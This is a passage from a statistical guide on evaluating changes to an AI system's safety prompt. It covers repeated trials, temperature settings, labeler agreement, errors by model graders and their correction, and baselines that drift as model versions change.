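In the example, a single trial per item gave a paired variance of 0.154. Suppose the true value is 0.16, made up of a data variance of 0.04 and a prediction variance of 0.12. The standard error then depends on the number of trials as follows:

| Trials per item, each prompt | Standard error | Change needed for p < 0.05 | Power for an 8-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
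| 1 | 5.7 points | 11.1 points | 29% |
| 2 | 4.5 points | 8.8 points | 43% |
| 3 | 4.0 points | 7.8 points | 52% |
| 5 | 3.6 points | 7.0 points | 61% |
| 10 | 3.2 points | 6.3 points | 70% |
| No limit | 2.8 points | 5.5 points | 81% |

The last two columns use the normal approximation, which is somewhat optimistic for small suites. Running five trials per item more than doubles the power, and later trials add less. More trials can't bring the standard error below 2.8 points, the uncertainty from having only 50 items, so reducing it further requires more items.

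When a comparison is limited to these 50 requests, data variance does not contribute to the error, and the standard error with five trials is 2.2 points. That can be precise enough for a regression suite.

Repeated trials would help much less if most of the variance came from the data. For example, if the data variance were 0.12 and the prediction variance 0.04, five trials would lower the standard error only from 5.7 to 5.1 points. A team therefore needs to estimate both components before it runs many trials.

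### Testing item averages

Five trials on 50 items produce 250 results for each prompt, but the five replies to each request are related, like five paraphrases of it, so the results are not equivalent to 250 separate items. Treating them as independent gives a standard error of √(0.16/250), or 2.5 points, which must be too low because even unlimited trials on this suite could only reduce it to 2.8 points. If the edit made no difference to the overall pass rate, a test that assumed independence would give a false alarm about 17% of the time instead of 5%, and about 41% of the time with 20 trials per item. A McNemar test on all 250 pairs has the same fault.

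The correct method is to keep the item as the unit of analysis. The team computes the share of trials that passed for each item under each prompt, and subtracts the old share from the new one. An item that passed two of five trials under the old prompt and all five under the new one gets a difference of +0.6. Suppose the 50 differences were:

| Difference in the share of passes | Items |
|---|---|
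| +0.8 | 2 |
| +0.6 | 3 |
| +0.4 | 3 |
| +0.2 | 4 |
| 0 | 33 |
| −0.2 | 3 |
| −0.4 | 2 |

The 50 differences add up to 4.0, so the average gain is again eight points. Their variance is 0.062, which gives a standard error of √(0.062/50), or 3.5 points. The permutation test gives a p-value of 0.037. With one trial per item, the same average gain had a p-value of 0.29.

Yang and Wang followed the same principle in an experiment where two models answered each of 40 impossible designs in two formats. This produced 80 comparisons, but they added up the two models' differences for each design before running the permutation test on the 40 sums.

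To estimate the data variance, the team has to correct the variance of the item differences, which still contains some prediction noise. With a and b as an item's shares of passes under the old and new prompts,

data variance ≈ Var(b − a) − average of [ a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) ] / (K − 1)

If the average of the term in square brackets were 0.096 in this example, the estimate would be 0.062 − 0.024 = 0.038. Wang found the correction essential in a test with five answers per question, where the uncorrected estimates had a typical error of 70% even with 2,000 questions. The correction is only for separating the two kinds of noise. The significance test should use the uncorrected differences, since both kinds affect the measured change.

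Another common practice is to run the whole suite several times and report the standard deviation of the total scores. This leaves out data noise, and it estimates prediction noise poorly because it reduces each run to a single number. In a simulation of 100 items with five trials each, Wang's item-by-item estimate of prediction noise had a variance about 500 times smaller.

Averages are usually a better summary of repeated trials than majority votes. Larsen judges reliability by how often a few replies give the same majority verdict as the full set, and so recommends one trial at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. But if a model complies with a harmful request in two trials out of five, a majority vote counts it as refusing, even though 40% of users who send the request would get a harmful reply. Users can also try again. Larsen calculates that in cases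 where a model complied at least once in 20 replies, a user would typically need two attempts to get a harmful answer. A majority vote is the right measure only if the product generates several replies and acts on the majority verdict.

### Fixed seeds and temperature zero

Fixing the seed or setting the temperature to zero can make a score more repeatable, but neither makes it a better estimate of how a prompt performs.

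With a fixed seed and batch-invariant inference, every rerun of the old prompt gives the same replies. But the seed is arbitrary, and another could have given a different score. The edit also changes the token probabilities, so the same random numbers can select different tokens under the new prompt. The comparison therefore still contains prediction noise, but reruns no longer reveal it to the team. A fixed seed is useful for reproducing a failure while debugging.

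Setting the temperature to zero changes what the test measures. Miller, as summarized by Didenko and colleagues, argues against doing this to reduce noise because it can turn prediction variance into data variance. Suppose a model answers each question on a true/false test with a single token, and its probabilities of answering correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature one, the data variance is 1/12 and the prediction variance is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero, the model is always right when its probability is above one half and always wrong when it is below, so the prediction variance is zero but the data variance is 1/4. With one trial per question, the two settings are equally noisy. With many trials per question, the variance falls toward 1/12 at temperature one but stays at 1/4 at temperature zero.

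Wang observed a similar shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 but smaller at 0.2, while the total noise stayed about the same.

Temperature zero can also bias the score. If the probabilities in the true/false test ran from one third to 1, the average accuracy would be 67% at temperature one and 75% at temperature zero. In a safety suite, a model that answers a request harmfully 30% of the time could appear to always refuse it. Yuan and colleagues recommend random sampling with several runs when a team has the resources, and 32-bit numbers when it relies on a single greedy run.

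There is a good argument for running the product at temperature zero. In Larsen's data, this made refusals more consistent for all four models, and Larsen recommends low temperatures where safety is critical. The suite should use the same temperature as the product. If that is zero, repeated trials will usually vary less, and more of the remaining uncertainty will come from the choice of items.

### Running a prompt against itself

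The simplest way to measure prediction noise is to run the old prompt twice and compare the two runs as if they were different prompts. Any discordant items come from noise in the replies or the grading. The expected share of discordant items is the average of 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is twice the prompt's prediction variance. If the new prompt is about equally noisy, this is also the prediction variance for comparing the old and new prompts.

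With the variances assumed above, about six of the 50 items would change on a rerun of the old prompt, compared with the eight that changed after the edit, so most of the eight changes could be noise. Their direction would still be informative, because the model moved toward refusal in all eight (the six fixes were harmful requests and the two breaks were harmless ones), whereas a rerun of the same prompt should produce changes in both directions. A single rerun gives only a rough estimate of the noise, because the number of items that change could easily be anywhere from two to ten. Several reruns, or results pooled from earlier tests of similar prompts, give a better estimate.

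Comparing a prompt with itself also tests the procedure. If these comparisons regularly produce significant results, the team is probably counting repeated trials of one item as separate items or making some other error in its analysis. If a model that samples its replies randomly gives exactly the same ones on both runs, the software may be returning stored replies instead of calling the model again.

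A suite that gives identical results at temperature zero on a quiet server may not do so when the server is busier or the requests are longer. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that one model's scores did not depend on batch size for texts of 512 tokens, but at 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 affected more than half of the steps.

If the changes between two runs of the same prompt are mostly in one direction, the conditions may have changed. In Yang and Wang's first run, Opus 5 rejected 9 of the 18 impossible disks, and nine days later it rejected 13 of them with the same prompt. On 20 impossible beams, it rejected one, three and none in three runs of the same prompt. Yang and Wang could not rule out changes to the hosted service, so they based their conclusions about prompts on runs they had started together. A team should rerun the old prompt alongside the new one, preferably alternating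 item by item, instead of comparing the new score with a saved one.

The team can measure how much of the variation comes from the grader by saving the replies from one run and grading them twice. The replies are identical, so any change in a verdict is grader noise.

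## Disagreement among labelers and errors by graders

Grading the same replies twice shows whether a grader is consistent, but it doesn't catch errors the grader repeats. Most verdicts also depend on a reference label that a person chose. In the 50-item example, the new prompt fixed six items and broke two. If one of the six fixes had a wrong label, correcting it would turn that fix into a break and reduce the gain from eight percentage points to four.

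A careless labeler may misread the task, for example by labeling the user's request instead of the model's reply. Careful labelers may still disagree because the policy is unclear or they differ on what is harmful. A model grader may misjudge a reply even when the policy is clear and everyone agrees on it.

Labeling disagreements have different causes that need different remedies. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) recommend training and quality checks for careless labels, clearer wording for an ambiguous policy, and deliberation when labelers' values differ. They acknowledge that policy ambiguity and differences in values overlap. For example, a ban on "offensive language" doesn't specify whether people may quote such language for educational purposes, and deciding that requires choosing between values.

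### Cohen's kappa

Two people who label at random will still agree on many items. Cohen's kappa measures how far their agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people label the 50 requests. The first marks 30 as "refuse" and the second marks 28. They agree on 26 refusals and 18 answers, so their observed agreement is 44/50, or 88%. If they had assigned the same numbers of labels at random, they would have agreed on average on 0.60 × 0.56 + 0.40 × 0.44 = 51.2% of requests. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.512) / (1 − 0.512), or 0.75.

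Kappa falls when one label dominates. If both people marked 45 of the 50 requests as "refuse" and still agreed on 44 items, chance agreement would be 82% and kappa only 0.33. *MHSafeEval* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a model grader and two experts judged 100 counseling dialogues covering various kinds of harm. The grader matched the experts' verdicts 77.9% to 86.8% of the time, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. Raw agreement alone would have made the grader look much better, so a team should report both figures.

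### Measured disagreement on safety material

Agreement can be high when a few people apply a detailed policy. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 4,000 Bluesky posts under the platform's moderation policy. Two of the researchers judged each post independently and a third settled disputes. Kappa was 0.81. Some of that agreement probably came from easy cases, since 1,000 of the posts were from verified organizations and the researchers judged none of those unsafe.

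Majumdar and colleagues also asked models to cite the rules behind their decisions. Models that reached different decisions tended to cite different parts of the policy. For example, one model labeled certain posts rude and cited the definition of rudeness, while another labeled them safe and cited the exceptions. Such a disagreement points to a gap in the policy, and a team can close it by stating which rule takes priority.

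Clinicians agree less about conversations on mental health. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 model replies. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. If half the replies were desirable, kappa would be about 0.42 to 0.54, and it would be lower with a more uneven split. The same experts found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from the new model than from GPT-4o. An improvement that large can be detected despite considerable disagreement, but a small one may not be.

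Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found much lower agreement. After a 90-minute training session, three psychiatrists rated 360 replies on eight five-point scales. Only about 27% of the variance in their ratings reflected differences between the replies. The psychiatrists disagreed most on replies about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts.

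Much of the disagreement was systematic. On the scale for boundaries and disclaimers, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 because they did not explicitly remind the user that the adviser was an AI. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Of the 170 replies that this second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave 163 a 2. The average for those replies is a 3, which reflects neither standard. More raters would make the average more precise, but someone would still have to decide whether the policy requires a reminder.

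By contrast, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, report good agreement on a similar subject. Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations, and their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa that allows more than two raters. A model grader's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. The clinicians' form had 30 specific items on the chatbot's behavior, such as whether it asked directly about suicidal thoughts, whereas Jafari and colleagues' scales covered broad qualities such as empathy.

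The raters also differed. Bentley and colleagues' clinicians all worked for one company and received feedback after each batch of 30 conversations, while Jafari and colleagues chose psychiatrists with different approaches. The higher figure shows that trained people can apply one rubric consistently, but other clinicians might not accept that rubric.

### Wrong reference labels

When a suite only checks whether the model refused or answered, a wrong reference label turns every pass on that item into a failure and every failure into a pass. If the model behaves the same way under both prompts, the item still adds nothing to the difference between them. If its behavior changes, a fix becomes a break, or the reverse. When a share e of the labels is wrong, regardless of how the prompts behave,

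measured gain = (1 − e) × true gain − e × true gain = (1 − 2e) × true gain

With 10% wrong labels, a true gain appears 20% smaller. True pass rates of 82% and 90% would appear as 75.6% and 82%, a gain of 6.4 points instead of 8. The share of discordant items stays the same, so the number of items needed rises by a factor of about 1/0.8², or 1.6. In the 50-item example, the sample size for 80% power rises from 194 items to about 304.

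In practice the loss is probably larger, because borderline requests are the hardest to label and also the ones on which an edit is most likely to change the model's behavior. If 25% of the discordant items had wrong labels, the measured gain would be half the true one, and the team would need four times as many items.

Only discordant items affect the comparison, so the team in the example can recheck eight labels instead of 50. The reviewers should not know which prompt produced which result. They should check all eight items, because correcting labels only on the breaks would favor the new prompt.

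### Random errors by a model grader

A model grader judges the two prompts' replies separately, so it can misjudge one and not the other. Suppose it errs independently on 10% of calls. An unchanged item appears to flip if exactly one of its two verdicts is wrong, which has a probability of 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 18%. On a suite of 50 items, an edit that changed nothing would appear to flip about nine.

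These errors don't favor either prompt when the true pass rates are equal, but they make real gains harder to detect. In the example, the measured gain would again shrink to 6.4 points, while the share of discordant items would rise from 16% to 28%. The team would need about 539 items for 80% power, nearly three times the original 194. Grading each reply three times and taking the majority verdict would lower the error rate from 10% to 2.8%, and about three in 50 unchanged items would then appear to flip. This works only if the errors are random, because repetition doesn't help when the grader misreads a reply the same way every time.

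*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured how much model graders' verdicts vary between runs with a fixed model version and temperature zero. The graders chose the better of two saved answers to general requests, so none of the variation came from the models that wrote the answers. In a pilot with 50 requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each pair of answers ten times. Any two runs disagreed on 6.4% of pairs on average. All ten verdicts matched for 40 pairs, and for the other ten, two runs differed about a third of the time. The same model won overall in all ten runs.

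In larger tests, graders differed widely in how often they changed their verdicts between runs. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts, while the highest rate for any grader was 9.7%. Ayyagari's graders compared the quality of answers, so safety verdicts may change more or less often.

In one of the pilots, Ayyagari's software could not find a verdict in about 24% of Gemini's responses, mainly because the model had run out of space before reaching one. Requiring a structured response almost eliminated the problem. A team should regrade these items, because counting a missing verdict as a pass or a failure adds another error.

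### When the grader responds to tone

An edit can change the tone of replies as well as their content. If the grader scores the new tone more leniently, the result is a false gain that neither a paired test nor a larger suite removes.

A grader's sensitivity is the share of true failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of true passes that it leaves unflagged. Suppose the assistant complies with 20% of harmful requests under both the old and new prompts, but under the new one it starts its replies with a polite warning. If the warning lowers the grader's sensitivity from 95% to 75%, and specificity stays at 100%, the measured failure rate drops from 19% to 15%. A paired test on 50 harmful requests would usually not find this false improvement significant, but with about 270 requests it would do so four times in five.

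The size of this effect varies between graders. In *Style Over Substance* (2026), Zhou, Ye and colleagues found that text that changed only the tone altered about 2% of correct verdicts from two model graders and at most 0.6% from the others. A grading prompt that excludes tone helped. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested surface features such as an added apology. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that they found apologetic language could shift safety preferences by up to 98%. That figure concerns preferences between replies, which are probably easier to sway than a verdict on a single reply because two similar replies can be nearly tied.

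A person can check whether the grader misses more failures under one prompt by reading a random sample of replies from each prompt without knowing which prompt produced them. If it does, the team can't trust the measured difference. Checking only the items whose verdicts changed would overlook any failures the grader missed under both prompts.

### The choice of grader and its instructions

Changing the grading prompt can move a score more than editing the safety prompt does. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 grading prompts with the same definition of harm and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 use each one to grade six models' replies to 400 harmful requests. DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful replies ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the grading prompt, while GPT-4.1's varied by only 2.1 points. Copyright was by far the most sensitive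 topic, with a range of 39.6 points across the six models.

Zhang had no human labels, so he or she couldn't determine which grading prompt was most accurate. DeepSeek V3 had a higher harmful rate than GLM-5 under all 12 grading prompts, but the gap ranged from 5.0 to 15.3 points. The direction of a large difference may therefore be reliable even when its size is not. If a team changes its grading prompt, it should regrade the saved replies from the old safety prompt before comparing scores.

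Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated how much several sources of error contribute to an overall safety score. The data came from AILuminate, a benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons, and consisted of 141 items, each a request with one model's reply. Three model graders judged every item using several wordings of the grading prompt. The variance of the average score divided as follows:

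| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Choice of grader | 43.8% |
| Differences between items within a category | 20.8% |
| Graders disagreeing about particular items | 16.7% |
| Wording affecting some graders more than others | 12.4% |
| Wording affecting all graders alike | under 0.5% |

The three sources that involve the grader account for about 73% of the variance. Adding items can't reduce the largest of them, because a strict grader is strict on every item. Messing calculates that three graders with three grading prompts would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of one grader with one prompt. Five prompts, three graders and eight repetitions would cut the standard error by only another 5%, at 120 times the single-grader cost.

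These figures are for a single score. When the same grader judges both prompts in a comparison, its general strictness affects both scores and mostly cancels, so extra graders would probably help by less than 49%. Disagreement about particular items does not cancel if the two prompts produce different replies. About 94% of the AILuminate replies were safe, so a suite of borderline requests could give a different breakdown.

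More graders also don't guarantee a more accurate verdict. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a single model matched the human consensus on conversations about psychosis slightly better than a panel of models did. Graders can share the same weaknesses, especially on hard items. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as graders of how well other models used software tools. On the hardest requests, with no reference solution, all six were between 77% and 82% accurate, whatever their size. A structured rubric raised one grader's accuracy by up to 6.5 points, but the benefit was not consistent.

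*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) suggests that some of these differences are about policy. The graders gave fairly similar verdicts on violence, but Claude Haiku marked most replies giving advice in regulated fields as unsafe, reasoning that a language model should not give such advice. If the team's policy allows that advice, the grading prompt has to include that.

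### Correcting a measured failure rate

If a team knows its grader's error rates, it can correct the measured failure rate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Let θ be the true failure rate, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains, the share of replies that the grader flags consists of correctly flagged failures and wrongly flagged passes:

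p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose the grader flags 60 of 300 replies, or 20%. On a calibration set of replies that people have also labelled, it flags 90% of the failures and leaves 95% of the passes unflagged. The corrected failure rate is (0.20 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.15/0.85, or 17.6%.

The sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. If m₁ failures and m₀ passes in the calibration set are separate from the n graded replies, the standard error is approximately

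SE = √[ p(1 − p)/n + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

A small calibration set makes the interval much wider:

| Calibration set | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 failures and 20 passes | 6.6–28.7% |
| 100 failures and 100 passes | 10.8–24.5% |
| Error rates known exactly | 12.3–23.0% |

The first interval is only a rough guide. Even with 19 of 20 passes left unflagged, the specificity could plausibly be 80%, in which case all 60 flags could be false alarms. When failures are rare, uncertainty about the specificity matters most, so labelling more passes helps more than labelling more failures. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to divide the labelling between passes and failures to shorten the interval.

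The correction can also give impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a specificity estimate based on three labels produced negative rates in three of four cases. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected accuracy scores were above 100%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when q₀ + q₁ − 1 is small, meaning the grader is not much better than chance.

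The correction does not require the calibration set to have the same failure rate as the test. In simulations in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), it stayed almost unbiased as the failure rate changed. A method based on the grader's numerical scores gave intervals nine times narrower but became biased when the two rates differed.

The correction does not help a team decide whether an edit worked. If the grader has the same error rates on both prompts' replies, the corrected difference is the measured difference divided by q₀ + q₁ − 1. Its standard error grows by at least the same factor, so the evidence gets no stronger. If the error rates differ between prompts, each prompt needs its own calibration set. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used 48 calibration items on each side, and the interval for the difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points.

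### Certifying a maximum failure rate

A team may instead want to show that the failure rate is below a limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for this that combines a large set of replies graded by a model with a small set labelled by people. The null hypothesis is that the true failure rate is at or above the limit, α. A failure rate of exactly α would lead the grader to flag a share

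α′ = (1 − q₀) + (q₀ + q₁ − 1)α

of the replies. For a 5% risk of certifying an unsafe model, the flagged share must be below

c = α′ − 1.645 √[ α′(1 − α′)/n + α²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ + (1 − α)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ ]

With the same grader, 300 replies and a limit of 10%, α′ is 13.5%. If the team knew the grader's error rates exactly, it could certify the prompt when the grader flagged fewer than 10.3% of replies. With 100 calibration labels of each kind, the threshold falls to 8.9%, and with 20 of each, it falls to 5.5%. Because the grader wrongly flags 5% of good replies, even a prompt with a true failure rate of 0.6% would pass the 5.5% threshold only about half the time. Feng and colleagues call the loss of power from estimating the error rates the "oracle gap".

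Sometimes the human labels alone give a more powerful test. For large samples and a true failure rate R, Feng and colleagues prove that adding the grader helps only if

(q₀ + q₁ − 1)² > [ α²q₁(1 − q₁)/R + (1 − α)²q₀(1 − q₀)/(1 − R) ] / [ R(1 − R) ]

With a limit of 10% and a true failure rate of 5%, the grader in this example does not meet the condition. To meet it with the same sensitivity, the grader could wrongly flag at most about 2% of good replies. A grader that seems accurate may therefore be of little use for certifying a low failure rate.

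Feng and colleagues tested the method on two sets of toxic or hateful comments and on SafeRLHF, a set of safety data for chatbots. The method kept false certifications near the intended 5% and beat human labels alone when the grader was good. Prediction-powered inference, another way to combine human and grader labels, usually had more power. It starts from the failure rate in the human labels and adjusts it by the difference between the grader's flag rates on examples with and without human labels. Feng and colleagues prefer their own method because it shows how the grader errs, which helps a team choose a grader.

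The test relies on a normal approximation that can be inaccurate when the calibration set is tiny or failures are very rare. It also assumes that the human labels are correct, which is doubtful for contested safety questions. If a team uses the calibration set to choose between graders, it needs fresh labels to estimate the chosen grader's error rates.

### Four ways to handle disputed labels

How a team handles disagreement among labelers changes what the score means. The team can take a majority vote, ask one person to decide, keep the split as a "soft" label or remove the item.

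Suppose three labelers had judged the 50 requests in the example and split two to one on ten of them, including three of the six fixes and one of the two breaks. The original labels followed the majority. Suppose also that an adjudicator sides with the minority on one of the disputed fixes and with the majority on the other nine items. The same replies then give four different results:

| Method | Measured gain | p-value | What the score measures |
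|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 8.0 points | 0.29 | Agreement with most labelers |
| Adjudication | 4.0 points | 0.73 | Agreement with the adjudicator's reading of the policy |
| Soft labels | 5.3 points | 0.28 | Expected agreement with a randomly chosen labeler |
| Removal | 5.0 points | 0.63 | Performance on undisputed items |

A majority vote removes most independent errors that labelers make through carelessness, just as it does for graders. When labelers really disagree about the right label, the result depends on who is on the panel, and the score doesn't reflect the minority's view.

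Adjudication suits a policy with an owner who has the authority to interpret it. It is most useful if the owner adds each ruling to the policy, so that the model and future labelers can follow it. However, the adjudicator's errors and preferences also become part of the suite. Adjudication and majority vote often give the same labels. In Bentley and colleagues' study, the designated expert was in the minority on only 7 of the 113 ratings that split two to one.

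Soft labels give partial credit. If two of three labelers would refuse a request, a refusal scores two-thirds and an answer one-third, so switching from answering to refusing adds only a third of a point. The permutation test can handle these scores. But even a model that follows the policy perfectly can't reach 100%, and a harmful reply still earns credit if one labeler considered it acceptable.

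Removing disputed items makes the labels more reliable but the suite smaller and easier. In Bentley and colleagues' data, it would discard a quarter of the ratings. It also excludes many of the borderline cases that edits to a safety prompt are meant to settle. A team that removes disputed items should do so before seeing the results and report those items separately, because a change in the model's behavior on them may be the main effect of the edit.

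## Testing a prompt across model versions

In the 50-item example, the old prompt's 41 passes came from one version of the model, with particular settings and a particular grader. If any of these has changed since, the difference between the saved score and the new prompt's score mixes the effect of the edit with the effect of the other change, so the team has to run both prompts again under the same conditions.

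### Why a saved baseline goes out of date

A new version of a model can behave very differently on identical input. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026), 20 models reviewed submissions to a machine learning conference. With the same prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 rated 82% of the main sample acceptable, while Opus 5.5, released seven months later, accepted 12%. Of the 22 papers that both versions reviewed, 15 moved from acceptable to unacceptable and none moved the other way. Rerunning either version changed the verdict on only one paper. On 183 randomly chosen submissions, the share rated acceptable fell from 62% to 10%.

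Guo removed the scores from written reviews and asked Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 to rate the papers from the same critiques. Opus 5.5's acceptance rate was 17 points higher than Opus 4.6's when they saw only the critiques, but 14 points lower when they also saw the papers. A model that grades a safety suite does a similar job, since it also turns a text into a verdict. Upgrading the grader could therefore change the pass rate even if every reply stayed the same. Adding a constant to the old score would not correct for this, because the size and direction of the difference can depend on what the grader sees.

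If only the grader has changed, the team can regrade the saved replies, as it would after changing the grading prompt. Guo also suggests rescoring a fixed set of human-labelled examples with each new grader, which shows how much of a change in scores comes from the grader.

Differences between servers matter less, but they can still affect scores more than a small prompt edit does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) found that scores for the same unmodified model varied by up to about three points between server instances.

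### Fixed snapshots, aliases and retirement dates

A model name can refer to a fixed snapshot, whose weights never change, or to an alias, which the provider may point at a newer version. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that every Claude model ID is a fixed snapshot, including undated names such as claude-opus-4-6. Some earlier models also have aliases that point to the latest snapshot. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes an alias, chat-latest, that follows the model in ChatGPT. OpenAI updated this alias in June, August and October 2026, so a baseline recorded under that name can go out of date within weeks.

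A model's behavior can change even when its snapshot is fixed. Anthropic warns that changes to its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can occasionally cause minor differences in behavior. In September 2026, OpenAI repaired a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images. It kept the same model names but recommended that developers who use images rerun their evaluations.

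Snapshots also expire. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and requests to it have failed since November 30. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialized variants, but may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. It may also shorten these periods for safety or compliance reasons. OpenAI gave six months' notice for GPT-5 and three for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

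Providers can withdraw settings as well as models. The version of Anthropic's API dated October 21, 2026 rejects any request that sets a temperature. A team that recorded its baseline for Opus 4.6 at temperature zero can now reproduce those conditions only through an older version of the API. Teams have to run any comparison with an old model before the model or its settings are withdrawn.

### Unannounced changes

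Researchers have also reported changes that no provider announced. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment that used a dated GPT-4o snapshot as an evaluator. Its measure of coupling averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026, but the same protocol gave exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper concludes that a silent model update is the only plausible explanation. The change is far too large to be chance, but a change in the serving software or an undetected fault in the experiment could also have produced the zeros.

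Kaplan describes a clearer case, in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance of harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations reversed between the two tests. The name was an alias, so the provider could change the model behind it.

In the best-known early study, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large changes on several tasks. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that some of these were changes in behavior rather than losses of ability. The first version of the study's test on prime numbers contained only primes, so a model that switched from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "not prime" seemed to have lost the skill. The study also counted code as failing when the newer model had only wrapped it in formatting marks.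 A safety suite containing only harmful requests has the same weakness as the test on primes.

### Two prompts on two models

When the model changes, the full comparison has four parts: the old and new prompts, each on the old and new models. Suppose the provider releases a new version and the team in the example gets these results:

| | Old prompt | New prompt | Effect of the new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
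| Old model | 41 (82%) | 45 (90%) | +8 points |
| New model | 44 (88%) | 42 (84%) | −4 points |

The old prompt does better than the new one on the new model. If the team had run only the new prompt on that model and compared it with the saved baseline, it would have seen a rise from 41 to 42 and concluded that the edit was harmless.

The interaction is the difference between the two prompt effects:

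interaction = effect on the new model − effect on the old model

Here the interaction is −4 − 8 = −12 points. If the two effects vary independently, their variances add, so with equal standard errors the interaction's standard error is √2, or about 1.4, times that of a single prompt effect. If the edit tends to fix and break the same items on both models, the two effects are positively correlated and the interaction can be measured more precisely. With a correlation of r, the multiplier is √(2(1 − r)), so at r = 0.5 the interaction is as precise as a single prompt effect.

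In the example, one paired difference has a standard error of 5.5 points, so the interaction has a standard error of about 7.8. An observed interaction has to reach about 15 points to be significant, and the true interaction has to be about 22 points for the test to have 80% power. Detecting an eight-point interaction with that power would take roughly 380 items.

Suppose the new prompt fixes three items and breaks five on the new model, and none of these eight items changed on the old model. The interaction's 95% interval then runs from about −27 to +3 points, and the permutation test gives a p-value of 0.21, so the team can't tell whether the two models respond differently to the new prompt. With the variances assumed earlier for repeated trials, running each item five times in all four combinations of prompt and model would lower the standard error to about 5 points and would require 1,000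 replies.

A team that is moving to the new model can choose a prompt without measuring the interaction. It needs only the bottom row, which is an ordinary paired comparison on the new model. The interaction matters if the team will keep using both models and wants to know whether one prompt works for both, or if it wants to use results from the old model as evidence about the new one.

Fifty items are too few to rule out an interaction between prompt and model. If there is one, the average of the two prompt effects, +2 points, describes neither model, even though averaging would lower the standard error to 3.9 points.

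An edit can have a statistically significant effect on one model and a non-significant effect on another even when the two effects are almost the same size. To establish an interaction, meaning that the edit's effect differs between the models, the team has to test the difference between the two effects.

### Commey's five prompts on two models

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) tested five prompt conditions on two small open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Condition A was a minimal baseline. B added a short instruction-following wrapper, C appended generic rules to the user's prompt, and D used a longer, supposedly improved system prompt. E added general guidance worded to avoid conflict with the task.

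Each model ran once, at temperature zero, on three suites of 30 cases. The first suite required data in strict JSON. The second required answers from supplied sources, with citations, and the third tested instruction following, including some refusals. Simple programs checked the replies, and a case passed only if the reply met every check.

| Suite | Model | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
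| Data extraction | Llama 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Data extraction | Qwen 2.5 | 4 | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Answers from sources | Llama 3 | 19 | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Answers from sources | Qwen 2.5 | 26 | 24 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Instructions | Llama 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Instructions | Qwen 2.5 | 20 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

The generic rules in condition C cut Qwen's passes on the source-based suite from 26 to 9, while Llama's rose from 19 to 22. The same rules greatly improved Qwen's data extraction, so their effect depended on the task as well as the model.

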